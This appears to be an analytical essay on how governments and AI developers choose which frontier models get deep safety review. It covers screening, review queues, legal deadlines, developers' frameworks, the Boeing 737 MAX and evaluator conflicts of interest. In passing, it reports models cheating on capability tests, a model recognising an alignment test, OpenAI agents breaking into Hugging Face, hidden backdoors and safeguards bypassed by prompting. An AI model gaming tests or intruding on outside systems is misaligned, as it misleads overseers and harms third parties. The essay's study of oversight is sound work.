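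To see what a screen adds, suppose it takes half a reviewer-week per system. It flags 80 percent of the systems that have a serious problem and wrongly flags 20 percent of those that don't. The chance that a flagged system has a problem is then

p after a flag = 0.8p ÷ (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p))

For A, a flag raises the chance from 0.20 to 0.50, and a clean result lowers it to about 0.06. For C, which nobody would have reviewed, a flag raises the chance from 0.03 to 0.11. After a flag, a review of C is worth about 4.2, slightly more than a review of D was worth before screening.

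Screening all four systems takes two weeks and leaves ten for deep review, so the team can no longer review both A and D. It still does better, because it can choose which systems to review after seeing the flags. Averaged over all sixteen possible combinations of flags, its best choice is worth about 16.6, compared with 13.38 for using all 12 weeks for deep review. If the screen takes a full week per system, the average falls to about 15.1. If the screen takes half a week but flags only half of the dangerous systems, the average is 13.8, only slightly better than not screening.

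The case for screening depends on how often the screen misses a dangerous system. The UK institute said that how well cheap tests can substitute for expensive ones is an open scientific question, and raised the possibility of false negatives. It also says in its research agenda that rapid automated tests of hacking often fail to show a model's full capabilities. The institute therefore also has teams of cyber and AI specialists probe models by hand, which gives a better idea of what a sophisticated attacker could achieve.

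Screens can also produce false alarms. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test may not have the ability the test was meant to measure, so someone has to check how it got the score before the team spends weeks reviewing the model.

Unequal testing effort can also distort a screen. Tests run with little compute understate what a model can do, so testers who give one developer's model more compute than another's will flag it more often even if the two are equally dangerous. They should start with the same amount of compute for every system and add more only under a rule that applies to all. The institute has released a tool, optstop, that could support such a rule by continuing each test until the estimate is precise or stable enough.

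### Shorter reviews of more systems

The four-system example assumes that a review is either completed or not done at all. A team could instead give all four systems half-length reviews, which would take 11 weeks in total. Four full reviews would be worth 22.63, so the half-length reviews would be worth more than full reviews of A and D if each achieved more than about 59 percent of what a full review achieves.

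The team could review B in full and spend half the usual time on each of A and D, for a total of 12 weeks. This mixture beats full reviews of A and D if a half-length review achieves more than about 39 percent of what a full one does. Half-length reviews of everything are best only above about 88 percent.

Those percentages depend on the kind of problem. Reviewers trying to break a model's safeguards may find the obvious weaknesses in the first few days and less in each week after that. In 2023, the British testers got past safeguards very quickly with basic prompting techniques, and in a couple of hours with more sophisticated methods. For weaknesses like these, half a review may reveal nearly everything a full one would.

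Reviewers may have to design new tests and examine a model's internal activity before they have any real chance of finding a hidden backdoor, so half a review might achieve almost nothing. A team worried about hidden behaviour should therefore review fewer systems and give each a full review, while a team worried about weak filters can divide its time among more systems.

Spreading the time thinly can also give developers credit for scrutiny that their systems did not receive. A developer can tell its customers that government experts reviewed its product, and few customers will ask how long the experts spent. If the team uses short reviews, it needs to publish the depth of each one.

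### First-come queues and priority queues

The example so far assumes that all four systems arrive together. In practice, developers finish them at different times, and the team has to decide whether to start reviewing the system it already has or wait for a more important one. The UK criteria contain no rule for this decision.

In a first-come queue, the team reviews systems in the order developers submit them, accepting each one that still fits into its 12 weeks. If C and D arrive first, they take eight weeks, neither A nor B fits into the remaining four, and the reviews are worth only 4.93. If A arrives first and D next, the team gets the best result, 13.38, by chance. Averaged over all 24 possible orders of arrival, the reviews are worth about 10.3, so a team that ignores risk loses nearly a quarter of the achievable value.

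Reviewing systems in the order they were submitted leaves officials almost no discretion. Anyone can check a time stamp, and an official who wanted to help a company would have to falsify it. But developers can still exploit the rule. A large company with staff who deal with governments can submit early, or submit several minor variants to keep reviewers busy, while a small company may not know the queue exists until it is ready to release.

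In a priority queue, the team always takes the system whose review is worth most, so a new arrival can move ahead of those already waiting. This spends review time where it prevents more harm, but it relies on the estimates that A's maker was able to skew. The team may also never reach a low-ranked system, so C's maker could wait indefinitely for a review that would give its product some credibility. In many other settings, anything that has waited a long time gains priority. That works less well for AI, because most developers will release the system instead of waiting.

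Release also changes what a finding can achieve. D runs on its maker's servers, so the maker can still fix a problem that reviewers find a month after release. B's maker cannot recall downloaded copies, so *a* would fall from 0.9 to nearly zero on the day of release. The team should therefore give B priority over a closed model of similar value, even if the closed model will be released sooner.

The team should sometimes hold review time for a system that has not yet arrived. Suppose it has four free weeks, only C is ready, and D may arrive soon. A review of C is worth 1.15 and a review of D is worth 3.78, so holding the time for D is worthwhile if D has more than about a 30 percent chance of arriving. Developers can make this calculation easier by sharing their release plans with the team in confidence. Without that information, an official could always justify turning away one company by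 citing a more important system that might come from another.

Interrupting a review that has already started is usually a mistake. After four weeks of work on A, the team needs only four more to get the full benefit of 9.6. That is 2.4 per week, far more than for any other system in the table. But the team should still update its ranking over time. The UK institute suggested testing a system again when its developer adds tools or a way for customers to train the model further, and when outsiders discover new ways to bring out its abilities. Any of these can raise p for a system that the team passed over months earlier.

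A workable compromise is to sort systems into a few broad bands of value and rank them by submission date within each band, apart from any places that the team fills at random. Small changes in an estimate then matter only near the edge of a band. In the example, A and B would probably be in the same band, so the submission date would decide between them, and neither maker could change that by moving p a few points.

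### Taking account of other reviews

A review is less likely to find something new if another competent reviewer has already examined the system. Suppose an outside evaluator had a 50% chance of finding a serious problem in A if there was one, and found nothing. The chance that A has a serious unknown problem falls from 0.20 to 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.11. A review of A is now worth 5.3, and the team does better by reviewing B and D.

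The discount should depend on what the other reviewer tested. A clean cyber review is little evidence of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. The discount should also depend on how thorough and independent the review was, because otherwise a developer could arrange a short, friendly review to avoid a longer one by the government. MeriTalk reported that Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who wants mandatory government reviews, argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. That is a fair reason to keep the discount small for tests that depend on classified knowledge, but not for every kind of test.

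The UK institute says it has focused on areas of risk where its work would not duplicate efforts elsewhere, but it has sometimes tested models jointly with its American counterpart. These include OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in 2026. Joint tests let each institute check the other's methods and may save work if they divide the tasks, but they also occupy two of the few capable public teams with one system while other systems wait.

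If ministers will not say whether the British institute has reviewed a model, other evaluators may repeat its work, or they may wrongly assume that it has covered a prominent model and leave that model unexamined. Governments could deal with this by keeping a confidential list that shows trusted evaluators which systems each of them has tested, for which dangers and in what depth.

### When the reviewer runs out of time

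Even a good ranking leaves some systems unreviewed, so a rule has to determine what happens to them. Under the American executive order of June 2026, a developer may release its system even if the government has not finished reviewing it. Rep. Josh Gottheimer said on the day of the order that its voluntary nature "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026)).

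On 10 November 2026 he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make reviews compulsory. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to hand over information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would check whether anyone could use the model to carry out a serious cyberattack or to help make a chemical, biological or radiological weapon.

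The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes a single extension, so the maximum would be 60 days. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could deploy it anyway if the government did not finish the review in time.

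This default protects developers from officials who delay a review indefinitely, whether from overwork or hostility. It also means that the allocation of staff determines which systems are reviewed in time. Suppose three reviewers receive A, B, C and D on the same day. They have about 12 reviewer-weeks in the first 30 days, so they can finish A and D. With the extension they have about 24, which is enough for all four. But if four similar systems arrive every month, the extension only postpones the shortage. The reviewers will receive 22 reviewer-weeks of work a month and can do only about 12, so developers will eventually release some systems whose reviews are unfinished when the time runs out.

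An official could then favour a company by giving its review to an overworked team. A dangerous model could be released once the deadline passed, without anyone approving it, and the delay would look like an ordinary backlog. Developers would also gain from slowing the work. They could answer questions late or submit several models at once, unless the clock stopped while the agency waited for them.

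The opposite default is to hold every system until its review is complete. Developers then have good reason to cooperate, and a shortage of reviewers does not put unexamined systems on the market. But harmless systems wait too, and an official can punish a company by never reviewing its product. The best order of reviews also changes. A held system can't yet harm the public, so much of the benefit of reviewing it comes from letting a harmless product out sooner, whereas under a release default a review is useful because it may stop something dangerous. C has a 97 percent chance of being free of serious problems and needs only four weeks of review, so it might move from the bottom of the list to near the top. Companies would press for quick approvals, and the most worrying systems could wait longest.

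Some other proposals would affect what happens at the deadline. A Senate bill, S. 2938, would prohibit anyone from deploying an advanced system unless they comply with its evaluation programme, with a fine of at least $1 million a day, according to the text on congress.wiki. That prohibition depends on whether the developer complies, and a developer might have complied before the government finishes its tests. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model by emergency order after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If Congress passed it alongside Gottheimer's bill, the Secretary could stop a dangerous model that the NSA had not finished reviewing. But the Secretary would need evidence of the danger, and there might be none if the NSA had barely started its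 review.

A default could instead depend on what reviewers know when the time runs out. If a system has passed screening and the deep review has found nothing so far, the developer could release it. If reviewers have found signs of a serious problem but need more time to confirm it, the release could wait for a fixed further period, with written reasons and a right of appeal. If reviewers have not examined the system at all, the developer could release it to a small group of users first, provided the developer can still withdraw it. A developer cannot withdraw open weights after release, so the team would have to screen open-weight models early enough to have some results by the deadline.

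Congress is unlikely to settle these questions quickly. The House sent Gottheimer's bill to its Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees in November 2026. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse and he would have to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring expects the incoming Democratic majorities to press for frontier model safety legislation, but considers its scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

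## How developers choose among their own systems

Until Congress passes a binding rule, American developers mostly decide for themselves which of their releases get a deep review. Even where a government has its own testers, the developer decides first, because an institute that depends on voluntary access usually sees what the developer offers it. If a company treats a release as a minor update, it may run only quick automated tests, and outsiders may never learn that the release deserved a deeper review.

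### From trigger to sign-off at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could cause it: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has a High threshold and a Critical threshold for more dangerous abilities. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

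A release goes through up to six steps.

1. Someone decides whether the framework covers it. It does if the release has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks an existing report on safeguards doesn't already address. In doubtful cases the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from across the company, decides.
2. Staff run automated tests on every covered model. They have fixed in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold, and they report the results to the group.
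3. The group concludes that the model has crossed a threshold, concludes that it hasn't, or asks for a "deep dive". This may include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies and tests by outside evaluators.
4. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff report on its safeguards, and the group recommends release, further tests or stronger safeguards.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.
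6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

The automated tests are a form of screening, and the deep dive is a deep review. The process is weakest before either begins, when OpenAI has to judge whether a release could plausibly reach a threshold without the test results that would show how close it is. The framework doesn't specify who makes this judgement, and the Safety Advisory Group gets a doubtful case only if somebody recognises it as doubtful.

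The group also has limited power. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, appoints its chair, and can make decisions without it. This lets the company act quickly and makes one person clearly responsible, but the person who accepts the risk of a release also picks the people who assess it.

Small losses at each step add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI correctly treats 90 percent of dangerous releases as covered, its automated tests flag 80 percent of those, and the group orders a deep dive for 90 percent of the flagged ones. Only about 65 percent of dangerous releases would get a deep dive.

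Automated scores can mislead in either direction, as two cases in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) show. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers discounted the runs in which the model had exploited flaws in the tests. In the other case, Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that a high score might lead the company to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, so its score gave no sign of sandbagging. But in 52 percent of the samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, a reason for caution that the score alone did not reveal.

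OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes reviews at earlier stages. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use inside the company, and another before outside release. Staff may take these decisions to the Safety Advisory Group, but apparently don't have to.

### How the triggers differ between companies

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 relies mainly on published analyses. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on all its public models and some internal ones. Between reports, a new public model gets its own risk analysis under the policy only if Anthropic determines that it is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks the company has already analysed publicly.

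| | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| New public model | Applies to every frontier model | Separate analysis if significantly more capable, otherwise the next Risk Report |
| Update or smaller variant | Applies if capability rises unexpectedly and significantly, or if new features or access make earlier reports out of date | Same test as for a new model |
| Agent product | Applies if it substantially extends the most advanced capabilities | Same test as for a new model |
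| Internal use | Applies to agents that meet the same test, and to models that could pose severe risk during development | Analysis if risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those already analysed |
| Final decision | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Check from above | The board can reverse the decision | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some reports |

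Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out and interpreting the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. The trust and the board normally receive a Risk Report after the two executives have approved it. Both bodies must approve it themselves if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers already create.

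Anthropic has 30 days to publish its analysis of an internal model, but the period starts when the company determines that the model poses significantly greater risks, not when employees start using it. A slow determination therefore delays the analysis without breaking the rule. A series of modest improvements might also never trigger a separate analysis, because each system card (the document a developer publishes with a model, reporting its tests and safeguards) can raise the baseline for the next comparison. The public would still have the system cards and the periodic reports.

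Anthropic's classifications used to have heavier consequences. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has relied more on public goals and reports. It still promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong safety argument, but only while it believes it has a significant lead over competitors.

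The other large developers use different tests. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 relies on early-warning tests. If a model reaches a critical capability level, the company reviews a safety case (a structured argument that the risks are acceptably low) before any external launch and before some large internal deployments. Under its framework of February 2025, Microsoft screens its most advanced models on general benchmarks and more deeply assesses those that may have a dangerous capability. The executives responsible for its AI governance, or their delegates, then decide. Under Meta's framework from the same month, a leadership team can approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. xAI's framework of August 2025 relies more on fixed scores, such as a dishonesty rate below one half on the MASK benchmark, but company staff still choose the benchmark and run it.

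Legal duties extend review to some releases that a company's own policy might leave out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, a much lower threshold than in the *Preparedness Framework*. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal use only where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight.

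The same document separates full risk assessments from "light touch" ones. OpenAI may run a lighter evaluation when it updates a model, to find out whether the model needs more safeguards or a new report. Every six months, it decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It won't update a report if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer under the EU code's rules.

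The EU code has a related exemption from outside evaluation. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, signatories must bring in independent evaluators unless a model has already proved comparably safe or they can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The first exception avoids wasteful repetition, such as weeks of testing on a slightly smaller copy of a well-examined model. But the developer is the first to judge whether two models are comparable, and a lenient judgement can spare it a deep review.

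### When the label decided the depth

On 14 April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, so it wouldn't get one. OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, dated the next day, covers "every frontier model" that the company plans to deploy externally. It gives o1 and o3 as examples but does not define "frontier model".

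When GPT-4.1 came to ChatGPT a month later, Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave a fuller explanation. He said the model introduced no new ways of interacting and did not surpass o3 in intelligence, so its safety considerations differed from those for a frontier model. OpenAI also began publishing safety scores for its models, including GPT-4.1, on a public web page, so the missing system card doesn't show that the company skipped its tests.

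Heidecke's argument is fairly strong for dangers that depend on ability, because a model less capable than o3 probably adds little to them. The argument is weaker for dangers that depend on how a model behaves. Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, found that after further training on insecure computer code, GPT-4.1 gave harmful or hostile answers substantially more often than the older GPT-4o. He tested a retrained version, so his result doesn't prove that the original was unsafe to release. But a model can raise new safety questions even if it is less capable than OpenAI's best, and OpenAI used that lower capability to decide how much to publish.

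In an earlier case, a review body apparently never got to classify the system. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board meant to approve major releases. In June 2024, the New York Times reported, citing former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. It later confirmed that Bing had run small tests with an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

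Microsoft described the tests as small, which suggests how this could happen but doesn't establish the reason. A product team may think of a limited trial as an experiment, but its users are exposed to an unreviewed model just as they would be after a launch. A rule that requires review before "release" needs to specify whether such trials count.

Developers sometimes choose the stricter label for their own systems. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its unreleased Astra model might have Critical cyber capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, no longer only during training and evaluation. It also applied its strictest security rules, and many research jobs stayed paused until staff had moved them to safer computing environments. OpenAI estimated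 that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing used to run the monitored models. On 1 September, after further tests, the company confirmed the Critical designation in *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI accepted these burdens before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold. But Astra was its most prominent model, and the decision came weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The case is good evidence that OpenAI can classify a flagship model strictly when it is under pressure, but much weaker evidence that it would do the same for a routine update that nobody outside the company is watching.

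### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented example of a manufacturer's classification influencing what a regulator paid attention to. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that it was too high.

During development, Boeing had to classify how serious a mistaken activation of MCAS would be. For normal flight, it chose "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". According to the Indonesian National Transportation Safety Committee's 2019 report on the first crash, Boeing had to carry out the more rigorous kinds of failure analysis only for the two higher classes, so MCAS did not require them.

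The label depended on an assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it quickly. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in September 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to unintended MCAS movement in a simulator, but had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause it, which would also set off several other alarms. The board also noted that Boeing's assumptions about pilots followed guidance from the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The low classification may therefore have been honest.

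Boeing's description of MCAS also affected how closely the FAA reviewed it. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in June 2020 that Boeing had presented the software as a modification of an existing system that would activate only in limited conditions. The FAA therefore did not make it an area of emphasis or examine it in much detail. Boeing later gave MCAS considerably more power to move the aircraft's tail. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers told the inspector general they did not.

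The House transportation committee's final report, from September 2020, cites minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees noted that emphasising MCAS as a new function could bring more certification work and pilot training. After the report, Boeing said it had learned hard lessons from the accidents and had changed the company and the aircraft. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, it admitted that two of its technical pilots had given deceptive information about MCAS to the FAA group responsible for training requirements.

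An AI developer faces a similar choice when it calls a release an update, a variant or a new model. The Boeing case also shows why a classification shouldn't be permanent. MCAS became more powerful after the FAA had assessed it, as a model might after its developer adds tools or training. OpenAI's framework calls for a reassessment when such changes make earlier reports out of date. But the FAA missed the problem even though it could refuse to certify an aircraft. An evaluator with voluntary access has less information and can't block a release.

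### Which products outside evaluators received

The Future of Life Institute collected information on outside testing of eight companies' models from 2025, partly from the companies' own survey answers.

| Model | Outside evaluators | Deepest access reported | Longest continuous access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5 | Nine named groups, including the British and American government institutes | Version without safety training or filters | More than 2 weeks, up to 3 |
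| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK institute and Apollo Research | Early versions of the model | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed groups | Questions and answers, with filters off | More than 3 weeks, up to 5 |
| xAI Grok-4 | Unnamed groups | Version without safety training or filters | More than 5 weeks |
| Z.ai GLM-4.6 | A Chinese state research academy | Version without safety training or filters | Not stated |
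| Meta Llama 4, DeepSeek R1, Alibaba Qwen3-Max | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |

xAI reported the longest access, but it didn't name its evaluators, so outsiders can't ask them what they examined or how many people worked on it. For the companies that gave a duration, the figure is the longest for any one evaluator. OpenAI could have given one group three weeks with GPT-5 and another group three days, and the table would look the same.

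Outside evaluators finished testing GPT-5 only after OpenAI had deployed it widely among its own staff, while xAI and Z.ai reported that their outside tests came before broad internal use. A review that ends before the public launch may still come too late to address risks from internal use.

The developer also decides what kind of outside review a product gets. For GPT-5, outside groups ran their own tests, some on versions with fewer safeguards. For gpt-oss, its open-weight model, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results, as its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains. OpenAI had retrained gpt-oss to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. The company argued that few organisations outside the major laboratories have the equipment and expertise to repeat such an experiment.

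The reviewers spent several weeks on gpt-oss, and OpenAI changed its final retraining procedure in response to their review. It also published which recommendations it had adopted and why it rejected others. But reviewers who check a developer's experiment are less likely to find a danger the developer never thought to test for.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements giving Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire longer access to the company, partly to meet its commitment to outside assessment under a voluntary White House accord. Depending on the task, assessors can receive unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Transluce will look for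 gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, whether tests or internal use have revealed such behaviour, and whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI will provide "selected" models and training records for the first stage. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

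Other critics object to the assessors' limited access to employees and internal messages. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report reposted by Head Topics, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She said that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

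The assessors could learn from employee conversations that staff had argued over a release before OpenAI classified it as minor. But none of the four assignments, as ITPro describes them, covers how OpenAI classifies its releases. The assessors may therefore learn a great deal about the models OpenAI considers important without learning much about whether it chose the right ones.

### How rarely variants get published results

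Most information about outside testing concerns flagship models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, looked much more widely, searching for published safety results on 857 model releases by nine large Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and DeepSeek, from 2021 to 15 September 2026. It found results for 31 releases (3.6 percent), and only nine had results available at or before launch, according to Arab 48 (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

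SemiAnalysis looked through model cards, release notes and technical reports for a number or a substantive finding on topics such as harmful outputs, broken safeguards, privacy or dangerous abilities. It didn't count general statements that a company had evaluated a model or trained it safely. It didn't apply a flagship's results to other sizes and versions of the same model, so if a company published thorough tests of one model and released it in ten sizes, the count would show one result for ten releases.

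That choice lowers the percentage, but it suits the question of variants because testing one version doesn't establish how another behaves. SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank companies by safety, since the companies name and divide their versions differently. It also stressed that failing to find a published result doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. DeepSeek, for example, describes safety evaluations and simulated attacks in its public documents. The count shows how little outsiders can check about these companies' choices, but it covers only Chinese developers, so it can't show whether American ones publish more.

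### The case for letting developers choose

Developers have good reasons to make the first choice themselves. They know what they changed between two versions, which an outsider would have to infer from the model's behaviour. They can also test during training, long before they have a finished product to send to an institute. OpenAI's framework lets the company select a version partway through development if it expects severe risks before release. That could help prevent harm during internal work, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

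Developers can also act on what they find without anyone's permission. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its research systems. An outside evaluator whose access the developer grants voluntarily could not have ordered that pause. Only the developer has enough staff and computing power to run at least a basic test on every update.

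These advantages depend on the company wanting to find problems. In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and cites 80 incidents that he says showed a loss of control, ITPro reports. A court has yet to rule on these allegations. A developer's judgement of its own releases is also hard for anyone else to check, because outsiders lack the inside knowledge that makes the developer the best judge.

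A developer could keep the first choice of which systems get deep review and still make that choice easier to check. It could give evaluators a confidential list of every release, including limited trials and large internal deployments, with the label it chose, the reason, and any later change that might undermine that reason. Evaluators could then ask for a deep review of a release the developer had called minor. Compiling the list would take little work, since the company has to make these decisions anyway. It would give outsiders a chance to question the developer's classifications, a chance FAA engineers largely missed with MCAS.

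## How conflicts of interest reach the decision

A developer has an obvious interest in how it classifies its own releases, but others also stand to gain or lose from the choice of which systems get deep review, including outside evaluators, the donors who support them, the officials who direct them, and anyone who hopes to work for a developer. These interests can affect a system's estimated risk, its ranking, the depth and timing of its review, and what the public learns afterwards. Even a weak conflict can matter, since in the earlier example a developer kept its flagship out of review by lowering one estimate by a fifth.

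### Employment by the developer

A developer's employees can influence each of these steps, because they test the model first, propose its classification, plan the launch and write the system card. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, finds the same conflict in the design of the tests. An employee can lower a model's estimated risk without falsifying anything, by designing a test that the model will probably pass. How much this matters depends partly on how severe the danger is and whether outsiders can verify the result.

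Employees also help decide how closely outsiders examine a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework at 25 percent for third-party replication. OpenAI promises outside evaluations only if it decides that a release needs deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says the right mix of outside assessment depends on factors such as how close a model is to a danger threshold and how much expertise the developer has in-house. These factors are sensible, but they allow a developer with a large safety team to justify inviting no outside assessors.

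The conflict can also affect what developers publish. Interviews in a 2026 study of social-impact evaluations indicate that developers give low priority to disclosures that don't help sell the product and aren't legally required, according to a summary by MCML, a German machine-learning centre.

Thurnherr and colleagues point out that much of the necessary expertise and data is in the private sector, so handing all the work to outsiders is only a partial solution.

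### Fees and repeat business

An evaluator that charges developers for its work has a reason to keep them satisfied. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that evaluators who rely on continuing demand from the companies they assess could be drawn toward favourable findings. The pressure can begin earlier, when the two sides agree on the scope and schedule. An evaluator that wants the next contract may accept a narrow question or a one-week deadline, so that even an honest report covers little.

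The small size of the market makes this worse. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a handful of specialised private evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and only a few developers that take part voluntarily. An evaluator with four clients that each pay the same amount would lose a quarter of its income if one left. That developer could hire another evaluator or, where no law requires an outside review, go without one.

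Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). A legal requirement like this prevents developers from skipping the audit and gives auditors steadier demand, but the developer still hires the auditor and might replace a strict one the following year.

Large professional firms are also entering the field. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that Anthropic partnered with Accenture to set up a full-service evaluation practice, after Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators. A large firm may survive losing one client more easily than a small non-profit would. But it may also have other business with the companies it assesses, so the evaluation fee alone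 wouldn't show how much it had at stake.

Evaluators have begun to set limits for themselves. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluators, has proposed minimum conditions covering recusal and fees that depend on the result.

### Donations and shares

An evaluator that takes no fees still needs funding. METR runs on donations, and its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose any that remain in its assessments of companies. In *Why donate?*, METR argues that independent funding lets it pursue the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate. Its donation page says it cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

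METR's policy seems to have been looser in the past. Its head, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as elizabethbarnes, wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, with constraints such as excluding senior decision-makers and keeping these donations below half of METR's funding. She gave this as one of several reasons why METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

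Employees of AI companies often own shares in them, which could lose value after a damaging report. But some employees may donate to an evaluator because their employer's products worry them. METR's current rule excludes donations from both groups. The rule as stated on its donation page doesn't mention outside investors or former employees who still own shares, though METR's full policy may cover them.

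Donors can influence the ranking before any review begins by choosing which dangers to fund research on, so they rarely need to ask for a lenient finding. If most of the money is for research on biological weapons, evaluators will hire biologists, and a model whose main danger is hacking may have to wait for review. Donors who fear AI may also reward alarming results, which would bias evaluators toward severe findings.

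Ian Hogarth's early stake in Anthropic was in a single company, whose models his institute tested. Epoch AI, whose estimates of training compute can help outsiders judge which models meet an entry rule, has broader holdings. It states in *Support us* that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks within a diversified portfolio, and that any gains help pay for its work. It also promises to disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. Shares spread across an industry give their owner little reason to favour one developer over another, but they may give the owner a reason to prefer less review of the whole industry. Comparing how developers were treated would not reveal that preference.

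Ties through an organisation are easier to miss than personal ones. The US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether new medicines can go on sale, includes patient and consumer representatives on its expert committees. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 committee meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38 percent of the meetings, at least one representative was active in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies. At about 11 percent, the group's donors included the company whose drug was under review.

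Many of these affiliations were not mentioned at the meetings, and the public had no official way to find out who the groups' donors were. On the FDA's disclosure form, such ties belong under "Other Involvements", a section that takes up about 2 percent of the form. The study does not establish whether the ties changed any votes. An AI evaluator could miss similar ties if it asked its staff about their own shares but not about who funds the organisations they advise.

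### What the funding study found

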